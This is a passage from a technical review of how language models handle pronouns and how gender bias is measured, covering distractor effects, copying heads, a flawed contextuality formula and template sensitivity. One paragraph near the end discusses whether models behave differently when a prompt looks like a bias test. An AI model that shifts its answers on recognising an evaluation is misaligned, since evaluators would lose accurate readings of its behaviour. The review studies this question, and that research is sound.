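The right answer is "she" because the opening sentence gives the technician's pronoun. The sentence about the customer is a distractor, which means it is about someone else who uses a different pronoun. An item can have up to five distractors. The dataset covers the same 60 occupations as WinoPron and four sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer "xe".

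Gautam and colleagues tested 37 model versions from nine families. With no distractor, the best model chose the right pronoun 95% of the time. Choosing correctly there doesn't require much understanding, because the only pronoun in the passage is the right one and a model can repeat it. A single distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. With five distractors, Llama-2-70B was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four pronouns. Two people who filled in 600 of the items were each right 99.8% of the time.

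Results differed greatly by type of model. Decoder-only models, which process text from left to right and predict the next token, got steadily worse as distractors were added. Nearly all current chatbots are of this type. Encoder-only models, an older type that reads the words on both sides of a blank at once, did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added. One of them, MosaicBERT, still scored 87% with five distractors. That score may overstate its ability, however, because the right answer in RUFF is always the first pronoun in the passage.

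To classify the models' errors, Gautam and colleagues first recorded which pronoun each model chose when it saw only the final sentence. They then separated errors where the model repeated the distractor's pronoun from those where it returned to its original preference, leaving out cases where the two pronouns were the same. These two types accounted for 74% to 93% of the errors. In decoder-only models, the share due to repetition rose with the number of distractors and levelled off just below 85%.

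These are old models, but the pattern matches the later experiment well. In both, mentioning another person's pronoun makes the model more likely to answer with that pronoun instead of the one it usually favors. RUFF also shows that this effect can be strong enough to make the model contradict what the text says about the person in question.

### Copying, mixing people up, or misreading the blank

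Using "she" for the technician could lead a model to write "she" for the customer in at least three ways. The model may repeat a recent word regardless of whom it describes. It may correctly link the blank to the customer but apply the technician's gender to both people. Or it may link the blank to the technician.

The comprehension questions bear on all three. The table shows the share of correct answers:

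| Model | Who is the blank? (2 options) | Gender of the other person (3 options) | Part of speech (7 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% | 85% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 73% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 36% | 99% |

The models could evidently follow the questions, since they nearly always recognised that the blank needed a pronoun. But Llama and Qwen were close to chance at identifying whom the pronoun referred to, so misreading is a serious possible explanation for their results.

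Misreading alone does not seem to explain the whole shift, though. By the earlier calculation, it would produce a gap between the two primes of 26 percentage points for Phi-4 and Gemma, 38 for GPT-OSS, 42 for Llama and 55 for Qwen. Llama should therefore react more strongly to the priming pronoun than GPT-OSS does, but the pronoun was most informative in GPT-OSS and least informative in Llama. Five models are too few to prove much, however, and a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect how it read the passage when filling the blank.

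Models may also fail for different reasons. Qwen reported the other person's gender correctly in 36% of trials, barely above the 33% expected from choosing randomly among three options. If it can't identify the technician as a woman, it probably isn't transferring her gender to the customer and seems more likely to be repeating the word. Llama reported the other person's gender almost perfectly but often failed to identify the person in the blank, so misreading is a more plausible explanation for its errors.

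*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on copying by examining the internals of ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on RUFF items with at most one distractor. The researchers looked for three processes: retrieving the pronoun the text used for the person, repeating the latest pronoun, and choosing the pronoun that fits the stereotype.

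To find the three processes, the researchers ran a model on two passages and replaced part of its internal state on one passage with the corresponding part from the other. If the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts, the replaced part carries the information in question. They found evidence of all three processes in the six smaller models where they ran this search in full. They then fitted a formula that combines the three processes and compared its predicted probabilities with each model's actual ones. The match ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is perfect.

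That scale is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so even inaccurate predictions can score high. A formula that predicted "she" in 35% of cases when the true rate was 60% would still score about 0.95. The change in score when a process is left out of the formula is more useful. For Qwen, removing repetition and stereotypes lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.700, while removing the pronoun stated in the text left it unchanged. For Llama, removing repetition and stereotypes lowered it only from 0.970 to 0.949.

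Trinley and colleagues also switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the place where the model is writing. In Qwen, they identified one head that copies the latest pronoun. Switching it off raised accuracy on 50 test items from 46% to 90%, while switching off a random head had little effect. Llama's accuracy also rose when they switched off the 21 heads they had identified in it, but switching off such heads in two other models made accuracy much worse. So copying a recent word interferes with the right answer in at least two of the models from the pronoun experiment. RUFF is a different task, but its text doesn't supply the right pronoun, so there is even less to counteract copying in these models.

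Kumar and colleagues argue that copying doesn't fully explain the results, because a further analysis found a deeper dependence on the prime in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. All three explanations also predict that the second person's gender will match the first's, but it doesn't always. According to Kumar and colleagues, Fulgu and Capraro's *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tended to give two people in a text different genders. The models may have learned this tendency from human writers.

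### How to tell the explanations apart

Some of the work needs no new runs. The comprehension question about the blank gives an accuracy a for every template, and the main experiment gives the gap between the two primes. A tester can fit a line through these values:

gap = α + β(1 − a) + error

Here α is the expected gap on a template that the model always reads correctly. If misreading explains the whole gap, α should be close to 0 and β close to 1. In an invented example, the average gap is 0.45 on templates where the model names the right person 90% of the time and 0.60 on templates where it names the right person 50% of the time. The line through these points has a β of about 0.38 and an α of about 0.41, so most of the gap would remain without any misreading. Noise in the accuracy estimate a flattens the line and makes α look too large, so it makes sense to confirm the result with the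 item screening described earlier.

Separating copying from mixing people up requires new primes, including some of those suggested earlier. The explanations make different predictions about the gap between the feminine and masculine versions:

| Change to the test | If the model copies a word | If it mixes up the two people | If it misreads the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only items where the model names the right person | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears |
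| State the technician's gender with "a woman" or "a man" and no pronoun | Gap disappears | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Replace the prime with one about a gardener and a neighbour | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap disappears |

A real model may do all three to some extent, so a partial drop is more likely than a clean result. The size of each drop would indicate how much each process contributes.

### Other languages, reasoning models and longer passages

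The pronoun experiment tested five small models in English, with two pronouns to choose from and no chance to reason before answering. Later work on the RUFF task tests some of the conditions it left out.

English nouns such as "vet" rarely show gender, so a model has little besides the pronouns to rely on. German nouns usually do show it. For example, "die Tierärztin" can only be a female vet. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tests whether gendered nouns help, using a German version of RUFF. When the passage mentioned only one person, models almost always chose the pronoun that matched a masculine or feminine noun, even if no earlier sentence had used it. Adding sentences about someone else (distractors) still lowered accuracy substantially, although the noun in the final sentence still showed the right gender. With one distractor, 57% to 75% of the errors in the three decoder-only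 models repeated the distractor's pronoun, compared with about a third if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong pronouns. The tendency to repeat pronouns is therefore not limited to English.

Training on step-by-step reasoning seems to help models handle pronouns, but it hasn't made the models tested so far reliable. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with versions further trained on step-by-step solutions, mostly in mathematics, code and logic, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Across six datasets, including WinoPron and RUFF, this training raised accuracy by 31% in relative terms. However, a distractor still lowered accuracy, and most of the further-trained models scored only just above chance on the datasets where chance can be calculated.

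Part of the gain came from learning to follow instructions, which five of the six original models had not been trained to do. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, improved less at working out whom a pronoun refers to and got worse on two of the datasets that require reusing a stated pronoun. On average, accuracy was about 20 points lower for reusing a pronoun than for working out whom it refers to. This is relevant to the misreading explanation because a model can get better at identifying people and still write the wrong pronoun for them.

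These reasoning models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models would respond to the technician's pronoun. Greater size alone does not clearly fix the problem, at least among older models. In RUFF, larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones from the same family, but a greater share of their mistakes came from repeating the distractor.

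Testing only two pronouns probably makes the models look more capable than they are. On RUFF items without distractors, accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she", and lower still for "they" and "xe".

The passages are also very short. Every pronoun prime is a single sentence about the same two people, placed directly before the target sentence. In a real document, the two pronouns might be paragraphs apart, and the effect could fade with distance. Accuracy in RUFF drops with each additional distractor, but each of those sentences also repeats the distracting pronoun, so the design can't separate the effect of distance from that of repetition. A tester could separate them by placing several sentences without pronouns between the prime and the target.

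## Testing whether the effect is more than copying the earlier pronoun

A model that writes "she" for the customer may have copied the technician's "she". If so, we can describe its behaviour on that sentence with two numbers, how often it would have written "she" anyway and how often it copies. Kumar and colleagues argue that these two numbers are not enough for many sentences, because the two pronouns depend on each other in a way that a constant tendency towards one answer can't produce. They rely on a statistic that Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) applied to opinion polls in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*

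### Two questions in two orders

In September 1997 the polling firm Gallup asked half of a sample whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Al Gore was. The other half got the questions in the opposite order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that 50% said yes for Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore the figures were 68% and 60%, so each man's rating moved towards the other's when his question came second.

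Question-order effects like this are common. More surprisingly, the share of respondents who judged the two men differently was nearly the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5%). Wang and Busemeyer predicted this regularity in 2013 and named it the QQ ("quantum question") equality because they derived it with mathematics from quantum theory. Dzhafarov and colleagues re-examined 73 pairs of poll questions and found that only one clearly violated the equality.

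Kang proves that ordinary copying also satisfies the equality. Suppose that the same fraction of respondents in each order repeat their first answer, and the rest judge each man independently. The copiers never give two different answers, and the rest give them equally often in either order. The overall rate of differing answers therefore stays the same, even though the individual ratings shift.

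The pronoun test replaces the two questions with the two WinoPron sentences about the technician and the customer. In one order, the sentence about the repair comes first, and the model fills in the customer's pronoun in the sentence about paying in cash. In the other order, the sentence about paying in cash comes first, with "she" or "he" for the customer, and the model fills in the technician's pronoun. The 360 templates make 180 such pairs.

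### The Contextuality-by-Default statistic

Contextuality-by-Default is a mathematical theory about answers people give under different conditions. It treats the answers about Clinton in the two orders as two separate quantities, even though the question is the same. It then compares how different these quantities have to be with how different their averages are.

Suppose every respondent in the Gallup poll had answered in both orders, with no memory of the first time. Clinton's rating differs by 7 percentage points between the orders and Gore's by 8, so at least 7 in 100 respondents must have changed their answer about Clinton and at least 8 in 100 about Gore. The pair of questions is noncontextual if these minimum changes are also enough to explain how the answers to the two questions match up in each order, and contextual if more changes are needed.

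In an extreme case, half of the respondents say yes to each question in both orders, but each person's two answers always match in one order and never match in the other. The averages are the same in both orders, so they don't show that anyone changed an answer. But every respondent must have changed one of their two answers, because someone who kept both the same would have a match in both orders or in neither.

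To apply this to pronouns, let X be the technician's pronoun and Y the customer's, each scored +1 for "she" and −1 for "he". Angle brackets stand for an average, and the subscript gives the order of the sentences:

ΔC = |⟨XY⟩₁ − ⟨XY⟩₂| − ( |⟨X⟩₁ − ⟨X⟩₂| + |⟨Y⟩₁ − ⟨Y⟩₂| )

The product XY is +1 when the pronouns match and −1 when they differ, so its average is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. The first term measures how much this average changes with the order. The bracketed term subtracts the shift in each pronoun's own average. A pair counts as contextual if ΔC is above zero.

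For Clinton and Gore, the association changed by 0.008 and the two averages by 0.14 and 0.16, so ΔC is about −0.29. The pair of questions about admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame broke the QQ equality, but even its ΔC was negative, at −0.42, because the averages shifted more than the association did.

In the following invented cases, the model uses "she" and "he" equally often for both people in both orders. All four averages are then 0, and only the association counts:

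| Second pronoun repeats the first, order 1 | Order 2 | ⟨XY⟩₁ | ⟨XY⟩₂ | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A model that copies the first pronoun at the same rate in both orders scores 0, as intended. A model that usually repeats the first pronoun in one order and usually avoids it in the other scores 1.4.

The 90% and 60% case is a problem for Kumar and colleagues because copying and random guessing alone can produce it. A model that copies the first pronoun in 80% of runs and chooses at random in the rest repeats that pronoun 90% of the time. If it copies in only 20% of runs, it repeats the pronoun 60% of the time. A model that copies at the higher rate in one sentence and the lower rate in the other has a ΔC of 0.6. A positive ΔC can therefore rule out copying at a uniform rate, but not copying at a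 rate that differs between sentences.

### The reported results

Of the 180 pairs, 52% were contextual for Phi-4, 39% for Gemma, 27% for GPT-OSS, 22% for Llama and 19% for Qwen. The results depended strongly on whether the prompt listed "she" or "he" first, and in GPT-OSS the share of contextual pairs rose with temperature. Kumar and colleagues take the percentages as evidence that the models are not merely repeating recent words and may be basing their inferences on a pronoun that refers to someone else.

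There is a problem with the formula in their methods section. For two quantities scored +1 and −1, Dzhafarov and colleagues give the average product as

⟨XY⟩ = 4 P(both "she") − 2 P(X is "she") − 2 P(Y is "she") + 1

Kumar and colleagues print the same formula with P(X is "she") × P(Y is "she") in place of P(both "she"). That substitution is correct only if the two pronouns are independent, and whether they are is what the test is meant to find out. The printed expression factorises into

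(2 P(X is "she") − 1) × (2 P(Y is "she") − 1) = ⟨X⟩⟨Y⟩

which is just the product of the two averages. In all three cases in the table the averages are 0, so the printed formula would give 0 each time, including for the model that should get 1.4.

In fact it can never give a positive value. Write a and b for the averages of X and Y in the first order, and c and d for their averages in the second. Then

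|ab − cd| = |a(b − d) + d(a − c)| ≤ |a| |b − d| + |d| |a − c| ≤ |b − d| + |a − c|

The first inequality is the triangle inequality, and the second holds because every average lies between −1 and 1. The right-hand side is what the bracket in ΔC subtracts, so ΔC is at most 0 for any data.

The reported 19% to 52% must therefore come from a different calculation. The simplest explanation is that Kumar and colleagues used the correct formula in their analysis but made a mistake when writing it up. Their published code should show which formula they used. Until someone checks it, the percentages are hard to interpret, because the correct formula needs information that the experiment doesn't supply directly.

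### How often does each first pronoun occur?

A poll respondent answers both questions, but in the pronoun experiment the researchers write the first pronoun and the model chooses only the second. Kumar and colleagues did this so that each measurement would need only one prompt. The experiment measures how often the model writes "she" after an earlier "she" and after an earlier "he". To calculate P(both "she"), someone also has to decide how often the first pronoun is "she".

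The researchers could weight "she" and "he" equally, since they ran about as many feminine primes as masculine ones. Or they could use the model's own rate for the first sentence alone, which they had already measured in the runs with no priming sentence.

The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model writes "she" for the customer in 90% of runs when the earlier sentence uses "she" for the technician, and in 30% when it uses "he". With the sentences swapped, the model writes "she" for the technician in 60% of runs when the earlier sentence uses "she" for the customer, and in 40% when it uses "he". Without a prime, it writes "she" for the technician in 20% of runs and for the customer in 50%.

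| | Equal weights | Model's own rates |
|---|---|---|
| Change in association | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Shift in the technician's average | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shift in the customer's average | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| ΔC | 0.20 | −0.48 |

The model's own rates are better weights than equal ones. With equal weights, the researchers set the average of whichever pronoun comes first, so the bracket compares the model's behaviour with their design. Kang avoids this by having the model answer the first question, leaving its answer in the conversation and then asking the second. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given the first yields the frequency of every pair of answers. The same calculation for pronouns could use data that Kumar and colleagues already have.

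With equal weights, the association in each order is the gap in the rate of "she" between the feminine and masculine primes, which in this example is 0.60 for the customer and 0.20 for the technician. ΔC is the difference between these gaps, minus an amount for each sentence whose average rate of "she" is not 50%. A positive ΔC means that the prime changed the rate of "she" more in one sentence of the pair than in the other, by more than the amount subtracted. Unequal gaps would not be surprising, because the sentences differ in their endings and in the person concerned.

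Averaging over the two option orders before computing ΔC can turn two negative values into a positive one. Take equal weights again, and suppose that when the prompt lists "she" first, the model chooses "she" for the customer in 95% of runs after the feminine prime and 55% after the masculine prime. When the prompt lists "he" first, these rates fall to 45% and 5%. The technician's rate is 50% throughout. ΔC is −0.1 in each option order, but averaging gives customer rates of 70% and 30%, which cancels the opposite leans in the two orders and raises ΔC to 0.4. A tester should therefore compute ΔC separately for each option order.

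Temperature can also change the result. At a low temperature, the rate at which the model samples each pronoun is close to 0% or 100%. If the weights are equal and the rates are this extreme, ΔC can be positive only if the model copies in one order and chooses the opposite pronoun in the other. Raising the temperature moves the rates away from the extremes and lets smaller differences between the sentences affect the result, which may be why GPT-OSS had more contextual pairs at higher temperatures. The model's underlying preferences are the same at every temperature, so the 27% partly depends on the temperature used for sampling.

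Kang ran into a related problem when auditing a small Qwen model with pairs of yes-or-no questions. The model was almost certain of its answers on 17 of 18 pairs when asked directly, and on 7 of 8 when asked to answer as a survey respondent. Changing which label stood for which answer changed several verdicts. Kang found no pair that was definitely contextual, though a few were inconclusive, and recommends checking that a model's answers vary enough before drawing conclusions from such a test.

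### Positive values by chance

Kumar and colleagues count a pair as contextual whenever ΔC is above zero. An estimate from a few hundred runs can be above zero by chance, and for some models this would happen often.

Consider a model that copies at the same rate in both sentences and otherwise picks either pronoun with equal probability. Its true ΔC is 0. With equal weights, four measured rates enter the calculation, one for each combination of sentence and prime. Call their sampling errors e₁ and e₂ for the customer and e₃ and e₄ for the technician. The measured ΔC is positive if

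|e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄| > |e₁ + e₂| + |e₃ + e₄|

The right-hand side always equals the larger of |e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄| and |e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄|, so ΔC is positive when the left-hand side is larger than both of these. With many runs, the three quantities are independent and equally variable, so each is the largest a third of the time. This model would therefore appear contextual on about one pair in three, and extra runs would reduce the size of the false positives without making them less frequent.

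Most real models should produce fewer. If a model leans strongly towards "he" after both primes, the subtraction is too large for noise to overcome. The risk is greatest for pairs whose rates average near 50%, so GPT-OSS, which had no overall lean without a prime, is probably at more risk than the others. The one-in-three figure therefore can't serve as a baseline to subtract from the reported percentages, but it is high enough that chance may have played a part.

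A confidence interval for each pair would deal with this. With 200 answers per rate, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps can be as large as 0.07, so a ΔC below about 0.14 may be noise. There are 900 pairs to test across the five models, so the tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Kumar and colleagues did examine how much the contextual pairs for GPT-OSS overlapped at different temperatures. Such overlap is some evidence against flukes, but it doesn't show which pairs are reliably above zero.

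Earlier users of the statistic were more cautious. Dzhafarov and colleagues found positive values for 6 of the 73 pairs of poll questions. In five of the six, the change in association was small enough to be due to chance. The sixth had a ΔC of 0.063 and a p-value of 0.008, but with 73 pairs, the probability of at least one false positive at the 0.01 level is 52%, so they did not count it as evidence either. They concluded that neither the polls nor the other behavioural experiments they examined gave evidence of contextuality.

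Two years later, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, found contextuality in people after all. They told 1,799 respondents which characters in Andersen's story are beautiful, unattractive, kind or evil. Each respondent then chose one of two characters and, from two traits, the one that matched. A four-question version of the statistic was 0.452 for the correct answers. Resampling the data 400,000 times gave a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.226 to 0.668.

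### What "irreducible" can support

Kumar and colleagues describe a positive ΔC as an irreducible dependence between the two pronouns, and conclude that evaluators have to assess each context separately. Here "irreducible" means only that the shifts in the averages are too small to account for the change in association. The theory calls those shifts "direct influences". Cervantes and Dzhafarov use this term for a difference between two distributions, whatever process caused it, and they warn against the kind of reading that would equate it with copying.

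Subtracting the direct influences therefore doesn't subtract copying. When the model repeats the first pronoun 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, copying causes everything interesting about its answers, but the averages don't change, so there is nothing to subtract. The analysis doesn't show that a model has confused the technician with the customer or reasoned from one to the other.

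Some positive results also depend heavily on the design of the test. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) studied BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, using about 52 million sets of three statements. One set is about an apple and a strawberry: one of them is red and the same one is round; one is round and the same one is sweet; one is sweet and the other one is red. The three statements can't all be true. BERT chose only the fruit for the first adjective in each statement, and the words "same" and "other" determined the fruit for the second.

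The association was thus as inconsistent as possible before BERT gave any answer. A set counted as contextual unless BERT's preference for one of the nouns shifted too much between statements, and 71.1% of the sets met this criterion. Many were borderline, since the total shift was most often close to the cutoff of 2, and one randomly chosen example had a shift of 1.999. Under a stricter criterion, only 0.148% were contextual. The pronoun experiment doesn't fix the association in this way, so its positive values are more informative about the model, if the calculation behind them is sound.

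One argument for evaluating each context separately starts from Dzhafarov and colleagues' point that noncontextual behaviour is more constrained and so easier to predict, while contextuality without a theory to explain it amounts to unpredictability. If evaluators could not use a model's answers in one context to predict its answers in the next, they would have to test every context they cared about.

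But a positive ΔC doesn't establish that. The model with repetition rates of 90% and 60% is contextual, yet those two rates are enough to predict how often its pronouns will match. Evaluators need to know whether results from some contexts predict results in others. To test this directly, they could estimate a copying rate for each kind of sentence from half of the 60 pairs of people and use it to predict the answers for the other half. If the predictions were good, evaluators would need to test only a sample of contexts.

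The ordinary shifts show that a score from the bare sentence can mislead, whether or not the dependence is irreducible. This justifies testing in several contexts. Testing in every context is impossible because an unlimited number of sentences could come before a blank.

### A more direct test of copying

The copying formula from the comparison of the two primes allows a simpler check on a single target sentence. If the model copies at the same rate c after both primes, the difference between its shares of "she" after the two primes equals c. The tester can estimate c from that difference, then check whether the formula predicts both shares when given c and the share of "she" without a prime.

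In the earlier invented example, the share of "she" was 0.35 without a prime, 0.60 after the feminine prime and 0.25 after the masculine one. The gap between the two primed shares gives c = 0.35. With that value, uniform copying predicts primed shares of 0.58 and 0.23. The observed shares differ from these by about 0.02, which is within sampling error for 200 runs per setting, so uniform copying adequately describes the results for this sentence.

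Llama's overall results fit uniform copying less well, and one possible reason, as before, is that it copies "she" more readily than "he".

The Contextuality-by-Default test would not detect such a difference. If a model copies "she" more often than "he", and does so equally in both orders, Kang's formulas imply that ΔC can't be positive when the frequencies of the first pronoun come from the model's own rates. The direct check would detect the difference without comparing the two orders or assuming how often each first pronoun occurs.

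## What unstable answers do to measurements of gender bias

Suppose a model copies the technician's pronoun for the customer in half of its runs and chooses between "she" and "he" at random in the other half. It then writes "she" for the customer 75% of the time when the text calls the technician "she", and 25% of the time when the text calls the technician "he". A researcher who runs both versions equally often gets an average of 50% and may conclude that the model is unbiased. But a user whose document mentions a female technician will get "she" for the customer three times as often as "he", and a user whose document mentions a male technician will get the reverse.

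The 50% also depends on which passages the researcher happened to use. If a fraction w of them contain the feminine prime, the average share of "she" is

0.25 + 0.5w

When w is 0.3, the average is 40%, which looks like a lean towards men even though the model is the same. Researchers who collect their test sentences from existing text don't know w unless they count the pronouns.

### Average, spread and stereotype

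A report that a model "is biased" can refer to its average lean, to how much that lean varies with context, or to whether it follows stereotypes. If p is the probability of "she" for one role in one context, the average bias is the mean of p over all roles and contexts, minus 0.5. The spread is how much p varies between contexts for the same role, measured for example by its standard deviation. The link to stereotypes is how much higher p is for roles that people associate with women than for roles that they associate with men.

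These quantities can vary independently, as four invented models show. Each pair of percentages gives the share of "she" after a feminine prime and after a masculine one:

| Model | Nurse | Mechanic | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Nurse minus mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 50% | 25 points | 0 points |
| B | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |
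| C | 25%, 25% | 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 points | 0 points |
| D | 95%, 55% | 45%, 5% | 50% | 20 points | 50 points |

Models A, B and D all average 50%, but A follows the priming pronoun, B follows the stereotype and D follows both. Only C is biased on average, and it follows neither the priming pronoun nor the stereotype.

The link to stereotypes can also change with the context. In the pronoun experiment, most correlations with stereotype ratings were no longer significant after a pronoun prime. It therefore makes sense to compute the average and the stereotype link separately for each context, then report how much each changes.

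Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prejudice and Volatility*, proposed formulas for separating a model's average bias from its inconsistency. When the text gives no information about gender, they take 0.5 as the unbiased probability. With two genders, their measure of discrimination for one role comes to

total risk = average over contexts of |2p − 1|

prejudice = |2 × (average p) − 1|

volatility = total risk − prejudice

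For the model in the opening example, |2p − 1| is 0.5 in both contexts, so the total risk is 0.5. Its average p is 0.5, so its prejudice is 0 and its volatility is 0.5. This is the correct result, because all of the model's risk comes from inconsistency.

They do less well on model D. For the nurse, |2p − 1| is 0.9 after one prime and 0.1 after the other, so the total risk is 0.5. The average p is 0.75, so the prejudice is also 0.5 and the volatility is 0, even though changing the prime moved the answers by 40 percentage points. Volatility, as defined here, is above zero only if the model favours women in some contexts and men in others. Models B, C and D all score 0.5 for prejudice and 0 for volatility.

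Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA2, on occupations placed in sentence structures from Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 to 1, prejudice ranged from 0.25 to 0.87 and volatility from 0.001 to 0.08. They concluded that prejudice is the main source of discrimination. T5 had the highest prejudice and the lowest volatility. A prejudice of 0.87 means that T5 gave each occupation's favoured gender an average probability of about 93%, so few contexts could have pushed that probability below 50%. T5's probabilities may still have varied a lot between contexts.

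The same caution applies to two of their other findings. Training on human feedback lowered prejudice and raised volatility, while larger models tended to have more prejudice and less volatility. Both patterns could appear even if the models were all equally sensitive to context. If the context moves p up or down by 0.1 from an average of 0.80, the volatility is 0. The same movement around an average of 0.55 gives a volatility of 0.1.

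Their method also removed gendered words that describe anyone other than the person with the occupation. The test would therefore not have included a word like the technician's "she", so the low volatility figures are not evidence that models ignore such words.

### Prompts that reveal the topic

The contexts so far differed in what they said about another person. An instruction that mentions gender can also change the measured bias, and the change tends to go in one direction.

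Gao and Kreiss varied whether a prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. In the simplest version, the model had to continue the line "There is a person with [physical attribute]". A second version started with "Complete the following description", and a third added "while inferring the described person's gender". In three other formats, models had to give the first word that came to mind, choose the next word from a list, or choose between whole sentences. Some combinations were impossible because multiple choice needs an instruction, so the four formats produced 11 prompts instead of 16.

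Gao and Kreiss gave these prompts to six models and compared how often each model used "he", "she" and "they". In most models, mentioning gender changed the pronouns more than adding an instruction did. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where mentioning gender had hardly any effect and adding an instruction had a larger one. The effect of an instruction also depended heavily on the physical attribute, and for some models it ranged from no change to the largest change the scale allowed.

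The shift from "he" towards "they" was consistent, but "she" became more likely in only some models. In a regression on the relative change in each pronoun's probability, "she" was 0.11 above "he", and "they" was 0.25 above "he". Only 1.5% of the answers that began with "they" went on to specify whether the person was a man or a woman, so starting with "they" rarely just delayed a gendered answer.

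The answer options in the multiple-choice format could have contributed to the shift. In Gao and Kreiss's example prompts, the options include "She" when the prompt doesn't mention gender and "They" when it does. If the actual runs used these lists, the model could choose "they" only when the prompt mentioned gender. The other formats don't have this problem.

Gao and Kreiss found larger shifts when they counted the pronouns a model chose than when they measured its token probabilities, because a small change in probability can reverse a choice between two nearly tied options. They recommend using counts to measure what users will see and probabilities to measure the model's underlying tendency.

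They then made similar small additions to two published gender bias benchmarks. One benchmark contains questions such as whether women or men prefer to study a certain subject. Gao and Kreiss put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and left the rest alone. These are the results on one of its gender tests for four sizes of the model Flan-T5:

| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, with the label | Diversity of answers, original | Diversity of answers, with the label |
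|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

The label removed most of the measured bias in three models and reversed its direction in the fourth. The diversity figures make this look less like an improvement. These figures are entropies. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when the model always gives the same one. If the figures describe all the answers to the test, the largest model's split changed from about 62/38 to about 93/7. It would then have stopped giving stereotyped answers mainly by giving nearly the same answer whatever the subject, which in the terms used earlier would mean that its link to stereotypes shrank while its average bias grew.

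Gao and Kreiss also added the phrase about inferring the person's gender to the other benchmark. A score for openly gendered language fell by 0.22 to 0.65 in four LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models, and two measures of less visible bias also fell.

People might also answer more carefully if they saw the label "Gender Bias Test:". Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics and often disguise a study's purpose to avoid them. A shift after such a label therefore counts less against the model than a shift caused by the technician's pronoun. But it still means that a good score on an obvious bias test is weak evidence of how the model writes when nothing in the prompt suggests a test.

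Gao and Kreiss caution that their results don't show that models recognise when they are being tested. The training text may include published bias tests and discussions of fairness, and a model could simply have learned that such text tends to contain "they". *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* supports this caution. It examined probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, which earlier work had used as evidence that models recognise evaluations. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. Whether models recognise tests or only respond to familiar kinds of text, testers need some prompts that don't look like a test.

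### Rewording the template

Most bias tests use a small number of templates, so a quirk in one template can affect thousands of test items. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) checked how much this matters by testing RoBERTa-base, an older model, on published templates and on versions rewritten by hand. Language researchers voted on whether the rewritten versions were acceptable.

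In one task, RoBERTa classified sentences as positive or negative. The sentences came from templates filled with either male or female words, and the templates were then reworded. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". Of 40 reworded templates, 13 produced a different result from the original on whether the model favoured men, favoured women or showed no significant difference.

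The direction of the bias was fairly stable. Of the 13 results that changed, nine went from favouring men to no significant difference, three went from no significant difference to favouring men, and only one went from favouring men to favouring women. Across all 40 rewritten templates, 28 favoured men, one favoured women and 11 showed no significant difference. A verdict based on a significance threshold will often change when the effect gets only slightly weaker.

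The results were much less stable when RoBERTa had to fill a blank. Seshadri and colleagues measured the percentage of character traits that the model associated more with men than with women:

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| [Person] is [trait] (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [Person] was [trait] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [Person] can be described as [trait] | 6.1% | 2.7% |

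Changing "is" to "was" in the template turned a strong association with women into a strong association with men. Anyone who tested only the original template would have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion.

The difference between the two columns, however, stays small in all three versions of the template, at 0.6, −4.5 and 3.4 points. This difference is the relevant number for testing whether the model associates good traits with men and bad ones with women. A comparison within one wording can be much steadier than the overall level, because the wording shifts both sides of the comparison together.

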